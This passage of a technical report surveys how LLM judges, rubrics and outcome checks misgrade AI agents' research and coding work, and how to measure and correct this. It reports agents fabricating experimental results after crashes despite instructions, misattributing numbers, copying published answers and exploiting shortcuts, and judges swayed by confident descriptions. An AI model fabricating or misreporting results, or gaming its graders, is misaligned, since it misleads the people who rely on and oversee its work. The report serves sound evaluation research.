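The first version sets λ = 1, and setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even if the judge is biased, so the grader can choose the value that makes the estimate most precise.

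Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the human labels are a random sample. Applying their formulas to the even judge, with 200 human labels and any number of judge verdicts, gives these approximate 95% margins of error:

| Method | True score 30% | True score 2% |
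|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.1 points | ±7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.3 points | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++, best λ | ±4.7 points | ±1.9 points |

When the agent matches 30% of results, PPI++ makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 360, but at 2% the judge adds almost nothing. When an agent rarely matches a result, the grader can learn more by having people check a random sample of the Result Match leaves than by correcting a judge's score on all of them.

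*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a proof that these correction methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. This may often be the case for frontier agents, since the agent and the judge may be equally capable models.

Prediction-powered inference is risky when the labels come from submissions other than the ones being scored. Suppose a grader has old labels from submissions that met 70% of their criteria. The even judge would have scored those submissions at 64%, so the method would add 6 points to later scores. A new agent with a true score of 30% would get 36% from the judge, and the correction would raise that to 42%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 30%, because it adjusts the score using only the judge's error rates, which haven't changed.

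Experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) support this advantage. They held the true score near 51% and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 0.7 points of the true score on average, while a method that calibrates continuous judge scores was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the labelled answers were correct. Old labels are therefore more useful for the Rogan–Gladen correction, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the new agent's work.

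### When error rates differ between agents

That condition fails badly for coding agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three LLM judges read, but not run, code changes that 35 agents wrote for 250 real software issues. Li compared the judges' assessments with an outcome check, the software's own tests.

| Judge | Median FPR | Range across the 35 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% |
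| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% |

The judges wrongly accepted failed work more often when it came from stronger agents. Among failures on the same issues, the false positive rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of another agent program. The cause isn't certain, but a stronger agent's wrong code probably looks more convincing.

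The rule that weak agents gain most can fail when the judge has a higher false-positive rate for strong agents. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes for both agents, but its false-positive rate is 10% for a weak agent and 80% for a strong one. If their true success rates are 20% and 70%, they score 26% and 87%. The strong agent gains 17 points and the weak one only 6, so the scores overstate the difference between them.

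Some of these false positives may be errors in the tests rather than in the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5, a separate model, reviewed failed changes that most judges had accepted and disputed the test result for 23% of them. But adjusting for its opinions lowered the judges' average FPR by only 2 to 4 points and barely weakened the link with capability.

Li also tried correcting each new agent's score using the judge's error rates on its predecessor. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase arose because the correction magnifies random noise, but the increase was much smaller in simulations where the error rates didn't depend on the agent. With a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the average error after correction was only 5.2 points, but the sample was incomplete.

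A small mismatch can cause an error this large because the correction divides the mismatch by TPR − FPR. If that difference is 0.25 and a higher FPR adds 5 points of undeserved passes to the new agent's observed score, the corrected score is 20 points too high.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can also make a wrong ranking look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model,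 with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates differ between models.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on the length of the work it grades. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of sessions but only 18–48% among the longest third. Judges could therefore underrate an agent that succeeds through long, careful work. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

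Ameur and colleagues recommend having people grade a random sample of each agent's own work. In their partly simulated test with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same judge error rates left errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average bias stayed below 0.3 points. Graders should decide the sample size in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checks. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed ordinary 95% intervals after every item, the intervals contained the true score throughout in only 53.5% of the simulated audits.

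### When every criterion must pass

When a submission must meet every criterion to pass, a judge's errors tend to understate success. Suppose a submission meets all 50 of its criteria and the judge recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, independently. The chance that the submission passes is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. To pass half of such submissions, the judge would need to recognise each met criterion 98.6% of the time.

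False passes are much rarer. If the submission fails one of the 50 criteria and the judge has an FPR of 15%, the judge passes it on all 50 only 0.15 × 0.95^49 = 1.2% of the time. Judge errors can therefore raise the average score while lowering the completion rate for the same work, which widens the gap between partial and complete success.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests agents on questions about spreadsheets and passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, with about 11 criteria per task. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time. If every task had 11 criteria and the judge never passed a bad answer, a TPR of 99% per criterion would imply a true pass rate of about 43%, and a TPR of 95% would imply 67%. These TPRs are hypothetical, and the benchmark's judge may be more accurate because it can open the spreadsheet and run code.

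Allowing one failed criterion lets more correct submissions pass, but also more flawed ones. With ten criteria and a TPR of 95%, it raises the pass rate for perfect submissions from 60% to 91%. If the FPR is 15%, it also raises the pass rate for submissions that fail exactly one criterion from 9% to 68%. In an experiment with one model-written checklist, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

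The 7.7% figure holds only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge completely misreads one submission in 20 and grades the rest perfectly, it still recognises 95% of met criteria but passes 95% of perfect submissions.

Real judges are probably somewhere in between. People who grade several qualities of the same work often let one impression affect all their scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found it in LLM judges of essays, but none showed more of it than the more affected of two human graders. Grading each criterion in a separate call may help, but errors can still cluster when several criteria depend on the same code. In one case in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), one settings line decided several criteria, and the judge gave different verdicts on patches that changed that line in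 the same way.

Clustered errors also make human labels less informative. If *k* labels come from each submission and the judge's errors within a submission have a correlation of *r*, the labels are worth roughly:

number of independent labels = total labels / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If labels from the same submission have a correlation of 0.1, taking 20 labels from each of ten submissions gives about as much information as 69 independent labels. Taking two labels from each of 100 submissions also requires 200 labels, but gives about as much information as 182 independent ones. A grader who can collect only a fixed number of labels should therefore spread them over as many submissions as possible.

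## Testing whether weak or fabricated work earns credit

Evaluators can use human labels to measure how well a judge grades a sample of submissions. They can also test the judge on submissions written so that the score each should earn is already known. These need no labelling and can be reused whenever the judge, prompt or rubric changes.

The invented rubric with three branches gives 50% of the points for code, 25% for running the experiment and 25% for showing that the new method beats the old one. In this example, the graders rerun every submission on a fresh machine.

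| Test submission | Correct score | What a higher score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An empty folder | 0% | The judge awards points without evidence, or some criteria are true of any submission. |
| Correct code that no script calls | 50% | The judge takes code that could run as proof that it ran. |
| A complete replication without the new method's training objective | 62.5% | The judge assumes that the missing part is there. |
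| Correct code that no script calls, with a report of results that no run produced | 50% | The judge accepts the report as evidence. |

The score a judge gives an empty folder directly estimates its false positive rate on the easiest possible work to grade. In PaperBench, this tests the judge only on code criteria, because the other leaf criteria fail automatically. An empty folder also satisfies prohibitions such as "the code does not train on the test data", but a prerequisite rule can withhold that point until there is some training code. Outcome checks need to be tested with an agent that does nothing, because such an agent can pass a badly designed check.

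The judge is right to give the uncalled code 50% under this rubric, even though the submission produces nothing. A grader who finds that too generous would have to change the rubric.

Without its training objective, the new method trains the same way as the old one and does no better. The submission should lose 12.5 points for the objective and 25 for the result, but keep the points for finishing the training and recording the accuracy, for a score of 62.5%. A score of 75% would suggest that the judge detected the failed result but not the missing code. A score well below 62.5% would also be wrong, because the judge would be withholding points for parts that are still sound.

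The two submissions contain the same uncalled code, and only one adds an invented report, so any difference between their scores comes from the report. PaperBench needs this test even though it has a reproduction run, because its judge reads the agent's README.

A judge that failed everything would give the empty folder the correct score, so the test should also include a complete replication, which should score close to 100%. One submission of each kind is not enough, because a judge that makes no errors in *n* independent tests could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is about 10% for 30 tests.

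### An auditor that found the faults but kept the scores

*The Last Human-Written Paper* applied this approach to an LLM auditor that reads research packages without running them. Each package contains a paper's claims, experiments, code, evidence and a log of abandoned approaches. The researchers built packages from 23 PaperBench papers and planted the same five kinds of fault in each:

| Planted fault | Packages in which the auditor found it |
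|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the log records as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A narrow finding becomes a universal claim | 23 of 23 |
| A main claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment is linked to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 |

The figure in the last row is probably low because the auditor looks up the evidence for one claim at a time, so it rarely examines an experiment that no claim mentions. An ordinary program could check every link in seconds, and the paper recommends using one. The test counted only detections, so it doesn't show how often the auditor flags sound work.

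The auditor's scores were less reliable than its findings. It rates six qualities from 1 to 5, and the rubric prescribes a 1 or 2 on the relevant quality for a critical fault. In 22 of the 23 packages, the auditor marked the claim based on a dead end as a critical fault but still gave that quality a 3 or 4.

This is a bigger problem than the auditor's rounding of its overall means. The auditor rounded 17 packages up to the acceptance mark. Correctly calculated means would have kept them out only narrowly, even though each package contained five planted faults.

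The paper's remedy is to compute scores from the auditor's list of findings. A fixed rule might set a quality's score to 1 whenever the list contains a critical fault for that quality. If a package scored 4 on all six qualities, one critical fault would lower its mean from 4.0 to (5 × 4 + 1) / 6 = 3.5. The auditor's grading scheme also has a minimum for each quality, so a score of 1 could block acceptance by itself.

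A fixed rule bases the score on the model's findings, but it can't deduct points for a fault that the model misses. It also makes the severity labels more important, since the rule would deduct few points for a critical fault labelled as minor. Planted faults are therefore still needed to test the grader's list of findings.

In PaperBench, the equivalent error would be for a judge to describe a missing component in its reasons and then mark the leaf as met. Evaluators can look for this by planting faults in submissions and comparing the judge's written reasons with its verdicts.

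### Results that no run produced

Agents also fabricate results on their own. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on open-ended machine learning research. In eight of ten tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. According to its logs, this often happened after the code had crashed or a package was missing. The agent then generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results.

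The LLM judge found more of these cases than human reviewers did, because it had the code and the logs while the reviewers mostly read the paper. In one case, a reviewer suspected fabrication because the accuracy figures were unrealistically good, and the judge confirmed it from the code. The judge gave an average soundness score of 3.73 out of 10, while the human reviewers gave 4.42. A grader who treated the human scores as the gold label would have concluded that the judge was too harsh.

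The 80% figure comes from ten tasks and an early-2025 model, so it is a poor estimate of how often current agents fabricate results. The evidence that the judge matches human reviewers is also weaker than it may appear. Chen and colleagues found that the judge's scores did not differ from a human's significantly more than two humans' scores differed from each other. But the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence.

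Averaging scores for different qualities can hide fabrication even when the judge detects it. When agents did the whole project from idea to paper, the three models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 7.4 to 7.8 for clarity but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness. A plain average would be between 5.4 and 5.9, a middling score for papers whose results may be worthless. Requiring a minimum score for soundness would prevent this.

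Agents may now misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked the integrity of all 135 submissions, and 21 passed. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest had no source in the files, although an agent might have computed some of them without saving the output.

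A test with a fabricated report should include numbers taken from the wrong run as well as numbers that appear nowhere in the files. A check that only searches the files for each number will usually miss those from the wrong run. In the data that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, such a search accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

They built a stricter checker that uses fixed rules and no language model. For each number in the paper, it finds matching values in the result files and compares the words around the number with the labels on each value:

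match score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the number)

If six words surround the number, the label has four words, and three words appear in both, the score is 3 / √(7 × 6) = 0.46. The checker then repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different values. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and none of the alternatives scores as high. In one submission, the reported value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the value. Human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

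People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%). But the checker certified only about 23% of all the numbers, and people could also trace most of the uncertified ones (57% in one sample and 72% in another). Treating uncertified numbers as false would therefore penalize more honest reporting than misreporting. An LLM given the same evidence confirmed more of the genuine numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

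The figure of 21 passes in 135 also depends on the judge and the scoring rule. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, it passed twice as many as the original judge had, though it ranked the agents, grouped by developer, in the same order. Because a submission must meet every integrity criterion to pass, the agent running Claude Opus 5.5 passed with only 4 of its 15 papers, even though it met 90.4% of the criteria on average. The rule also makes grades unstable. In a repeat test on 52 submissions, one judge in *Into the Unknown* was 92.7% consistent on individual integrity criteria but only 57.7% consistent on overall grades. Graders should therefore run the judge several times on each test submission.

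### Judges that see only the paper

Some graders score the final paper without opening the files behind it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on 117 papers written by three agents. An automated reviewer scored only the manuscripts, from 0 to 10. Three agents then reviewed each paper with its code and logs, and the researchers inspected everything by hand. A paper counts as "underpowered" if its experiments are too limited, for example if they use one small dataset or a single random seed.

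| Agent | Score from manuscript | Score with code and logs | Paper doesn't match its files | Underpowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Codex's papers were the most faithful to their files, and its score fell the least when reviewers could see those files. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Compared with this stricter review, grading the manuscripts alone inflated all three scores and made Claude Code look clearly better than Codex when they were nearly level. The cause of the drop is not certain, because the two kinds of review differed in their reviewers and instructions as well as their evidence.

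The manuscript reviewer ranked Kimi Code last, so it could detect some differences in quality, but it separated good papers from bad ones poorly. On 200 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. Part of the human gap arises because the conference used the human scores to decide which papers to accept. Zhang and colleagues also read the automated reviews and judged that they favoured acceptance for 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected.

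A judge may also miss a weak experiment that the paper describes honestly. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and introduced one flaw into each, such as tuning one method more than its rival. The typical edit changed 2% of a roughly 1,050-word text. Models saw each original and its flawed version in both orders and had to choose the sounder design. Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

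That figure probably understates the model's ability. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, and a human check suggested that only 86% of the remaining pairs were valid. A perfect judge that guessed on the invalid ones would score about 90%. But choosing between two nearly identical designs is easier than grading one design alone, because the judge can see where they differ.

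When models chose the flawed design, their stated reasons were sometimes that it was more specific, openly disclosed a questionable step or followed common practice. A rubric can encourage the same mistake if it gives a point for documenting a procedure without requiring the procedure to be sound.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers criticized inadequate comparison with existing methods particularly often. This criticism is useful for grading only if reviewers make it more often about papers that deserve it. Comparing their reviews of a sound submission and a weakened one can test this.

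Rubrics for papers can also reward coverage while ignoring errors. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite 51 papers from a short summary, the original figures and tables, and the code where available. A rubric scored how well each section covered the important points, and a separate measure counted claims that contradicted the original. Claude Code scored higher than Codex on coverage (3.86 versus 3.59 out of 5), but it made more than ten false claims per paper, compared with about three for Codex.

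### Comments, length and confident claims

A code judge should give the same verdict on the same code no matter how its author describes it. Zhao and colleagues tested this in their study of prompt wording by showing a judge two pieces of code, one correct and one not, with a short note about each. The notes described one piece as having a longer explanation or a more confident tone, as approved by experts, or as a refined version of the other. None of the notes contained evidence about whether the code worked.

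The notes made the judges more likely to choose the favoured code. Accuracy rose when that code was correct and fell, often sharply, when it wasn't. A note that only described one answer as having rich formatting and interesting trivia lowered the GPT-based judge's accuracy by 15 points. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which redundant code that didn't change a program's behaviour swayed LLM judges.

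Two of the three judges were small open models with three or four billion parameters, much weaker than the models that grade research benchmarks. The judges also had to choose between two answers, and a small bias can decide that choice when the answers are close in quality. The experiment doesn't show how often a confident README would lead a judge to mark an unmet PaperBench leaf as met.

LLM judges can strongly favor fluent writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an LLM judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 on a scale based on head-to-head comparisons. The judge did better at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers, which it could check against a list.

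Graders can measure how much a README affects their own judge by scoring the same repository twice, once with its original README and once with a plain list of files instead. The code score should stay the same because the code hasn't changed. A small drop may be legitimate if the original README helped the judge find the right file, so graders should read the verdicts that changed before calling the difference inflation.

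### Training agents on rubric scores

A judge's errors matter more when developers use its scores to train agents. In GRPO, a common training method, an agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. Suppose seven attempts score 50% and an eighth, equally good, scores 60% because the judge wrongly passes one criterion. The average is 51.25%, so training reinforces whatever made the eighth attempt different.

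If the judge's error is random, later rounds will tend to cancel it. If the judge regularly gives too much credit to the same kind of work, training can make that work more common. The agent's score then rises faster than the quality of its work, and error rates measured before training no longer apply.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, used rubric scores to train an agent called Faraday. It has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. Each task is to reproduce one figure from a paper within an hour. The researchers took several precautions:

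- They hid the rubric from the agent, so it could not work through the criteria one by one.
- They used a coding agent as the judge. It had ten minutes with the code, the logs and the original figure, and could rerun the experiment.
- They averaged three separate judgements of each attempt during training. Reaching the same level of noise with a simpler prompt took eight.
- They included scientific integrity as one of five scored qualities.

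Hiding the rubric doesn't stop it from influencing the agent, which still learns from the scores. Averaging three judgements, like voting, can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. Because the total is a plain average of the five qualities, a low integrity score can directly lower it by at most 20 points. An attempt that scored 90% on the other four and zero on integrity would still get 72%, though serious cheating should also lower the score for carrying out the experiment faithfully.

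After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex on 60% of tasks from fields it had not trained on. Its gains therefore carry over to new papers, but they may not carry over to a new judge, because the same judge scored these tasks. Codex barely improved when the researchers repeatedly rewrote its instructions using the judge's feedback, which suggests that telling the agent what the judge rewarded wasn't enough to raise its score much.

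Human ratings provide limited support for the judge. Falck and colleagues measured how similarly two raters ranked the same attempts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 0.19 between the judge and people, and 0.30 between two people. If there were no ties, the judge and a person would put about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, and two people would do so for 65%. They chose tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

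In another comparison, people preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, when chance would give about 14. But Falck and colleagues had selected cases in which the judge already gave Faraday a strong advantage, so, as they point out, the result can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average. So it is still unclear whether training raised the agent's scores faster than its quality. The closest evidence of such a difference is from the medical answers that a model edited to satisfy an LLM-written rubric, where the gain on the doctors' rubric was at most 11%.

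A developer could measure the difference by saving versions of the agent throughout training and having people grade a random sample of each version's work. Suppose the judge's score rises from 40% to 70% while the human score rises from 38% to 50%. The agent has improved, but by 12 points rather than 30, and inflation has grown from 2 points to 20. The developer should also remove essential parts from the trained agent's submissions and check that the judge still notices, because the agent may now make different mistakes from the ones the judge caught before training.

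## Comparing rubric scores with outcome checks on the same work

The most direct way to look for inflation is to grade the same submissions with a rubric and an outcome check, then investigate why the grades differ. Graders first decide what counts as a high rubric score, such as 70% or more. Each submission then falls into one of four groups:

| | Passes the outcome check | Fails the outcome check |
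|---|---|---|
| High rubric score | The work is probably sound, unless both methods missed the same fault. | *Near miss*: one late fault spoiled good work. *Inflated score*: the rubric or judge gave credit for work that is wrong. *Faulty test*: the work is right and the check rejected it. |
| Low rubric score | *Hollow success*: the agent got the right answer by a shortcut. *Lax test*: the check accepted wrong work. *Harsh rubric*: the work is right but doesn't match the criteria. | The work is probably unsound, unless the task was impossible or both methods were too strict. |

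*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on one CORE-Bench task that come close to illustrating a near miss and a hollow success. The agent had to rerun a paper's code and report a measure of a classifier's performance. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, fixed a crash and computed the correct value, but hit the 45-minute limit before submitting it. GPT-5.4, running in another scaffold, couldn't find the data, so it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one of those. It failed only because it chose a number from the wrong experiment.

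### Rubrics and tests on the same code

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) graded software fixes with both rubrics and tests in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, a Qwen3-32B agent wrote 16 patches (changes to the code). A patch passed if it satisfied hidden tests based on the developers' original fix. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote a rubric for each issue, and GPT-5 graded the patches against it without running them.

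The rubric was good at ranking patches. A randomly chosen passing patch would outscore a randomly chosen failing one 88.6% of the time, counting ties as half. But failing patches still often scored around 40–50%, compared with 85–100% for most passing ones.

Failing patches often scored well on integrity, one of the rubric's four categories, which covers behavior such as not weakening the project's tests. If each category carried a quarter of the weight, a patch that fixed nothing but broke no rules could get 25% of the total score from this category alone.

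The rubrics were also too harsh on some good work. The projects' own fixes, which all pass the tests, averaged only 82% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, often losing points because the rubric was too specific about where to edit the code.

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 70% on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's objections as substantive, such as a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, such as a requirement for one particular fix. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because it called code without a drawing component the code needed. The patch passed the tests by returning a zero-size box whenever the component was missing. The 54% is uncertain because GPT-5 also graded the patches, and no person checked its classifications.

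*RECLAIM* compares partial and complete success on the same runs by agents trying to reproduce machine learning papers. An LLM auditor scores each run from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as at least a partial result and 8 or more as a reproduction. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts. On the 33 papers released with code and data but no trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 (67%) and reproduced 9 (27%). MiniMax-M2.7 got at least a partial result on only 9 (27%). Reproduction rates on these papers varied much less, from 15% to 27% across the four agents.

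The 13 papers on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only a partial result may include near misses, but a score of 6 or 7 doesn't show how much work remained. Lack of computing time probably doesn't explain most of the benchmark's failures, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowance.

RECLAIM uses one score to determine both partial and complete success, so it is not a full test of the four groups. A run with a low score can't count as a reproduction. But the auditor looks for hollow successes, and a result copied from the paper scores zero.

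The auditor's verdicts sometimes differ from those of human graders, and may also be wrong. Human graders scored the 396 runs that had started, and the auditor's verdicts on which runs were reproductions had an F1 of 0.82 against theirs. If the graders confirmed about as many reproductions as the auditor's 73, both confirmed about 60 of the same runs, and each confirmed about 13 that the other rejected.

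### Outcome checks that reject good work

CORE-Bench's automatic grader scored one agent too low. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, Sayash Kapoor reported that this agent scored 78% with automatic grading and 95% after manual checks. The benchmark team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

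Some errors came from the way the grader allowed for random variation. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should usually fall. The standard formula for three runs is:

interval = mean ± 4.97 × standard deviation

If the three runs give 0.912, 0.914 and 0.916, the interval is about 0.904 to 0.924. But if all three give exactly 0.914, the standard deviation is zero and the grader rejects 0.9140001. The check was therefore strictest for code that gave the same result every time. Other tasks had ambiguous questions, and the grader accepted only one of several valid answers.

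The best agents scored around 20% when the team built CORE-Bench, so few runs got far enough to expose these errors. Kapoor argues that people should check the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand, because the grading is often at fault.

However, regrading only one agent makes comparisons unfair. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a manually validated score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code but only automatic scores for the other entries. Some of those agents may also have lost points for correct answers.

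Checking only failures can also bias the result, because it can raise a score but never lower it. Nadgir and colleagues therefore examined successes too, using language models to flag suspicious logs and people to inspect the flagged runs and all the failures. They found 15 errors in tasks or grading, and 20 tasks with possible shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that the original authors had left behind. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, ten of them new, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% and the best agent 100%, so the high scores on the original benchmark were evidently not just a product of shortcuts.

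Software tests can also be too strict. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Researchers, helped by agents that could run the code, judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks the filter had missed.

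OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- The tests demand details of the implementation that the instructions don't mention.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce.
- The instructions are misleading or contradict the tests.
- The tests cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Most of these faults can make correct work fail, but the last one inflates scores. The engineers chose that fault as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because their tests required the exact class names from the original code.

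Adding 30 points to an agent's score would not properly correct for the broken tasks, because the agent may have passed some of them. The best pass rate in OpenAI's account was 80.3%, but by the engineers' count only 65.9% of tasks were sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed more than 40% of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that cover too little, and others may have come from the model already knowing the solution. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

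OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but has since withdrawn that recommendation. Experts built the Verified set by reviewing 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and keeping 500. Even so, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that a strong model often failed. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose those tasks for their frequent failures.

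### Outcome checks that accept bad work

Code that passes the tests can also fall well short of what a project would use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The model passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

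METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. None was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project as submitted. Here are the problems they found:

| Problem | 4 attempts that passed the tests | 11 attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 75% | 73% |
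| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

The tests showed whether the main function worked, but not whether the work had the other qualities. Staff estimated that the four passing attempts needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time the original work took. Someone who only wants a working function might call three of them successes, but a project maintainer would reject all four. Because only four attempts passed, the true share of passing attempts that are ready to merge could be as high as about half.

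In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

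METR divided every approval rate by 68% to allow for this strictness. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

This adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a true positive rate of 68% and a false positive rate of zero. If maintainers also wrongly approved 5% of bad patches, the correction would turn 34% into (34 − 5) / (68 − 5) = 46%. The 68% is based on 47 human patches and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in this example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

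METR doesn't treat the difference as a limit on what the models could do, because the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers rejected some patches for style. It found weak evidence that the difference was growing over time, but the trend was not significant when the sample included only the leading model at each date.

METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's much higher figure for flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it counts tests that could reject correct work, even if an agent's patch for that issue is wrong. METR's sample is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and stronger agents would probably expose more of the flawed tests.

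An agent can pass some outcome checks without doing any useful work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such flaws. The checklist separates *task validity* (an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability being tested) from *outcome validity* (a pass means that the agent completed the task). They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity.

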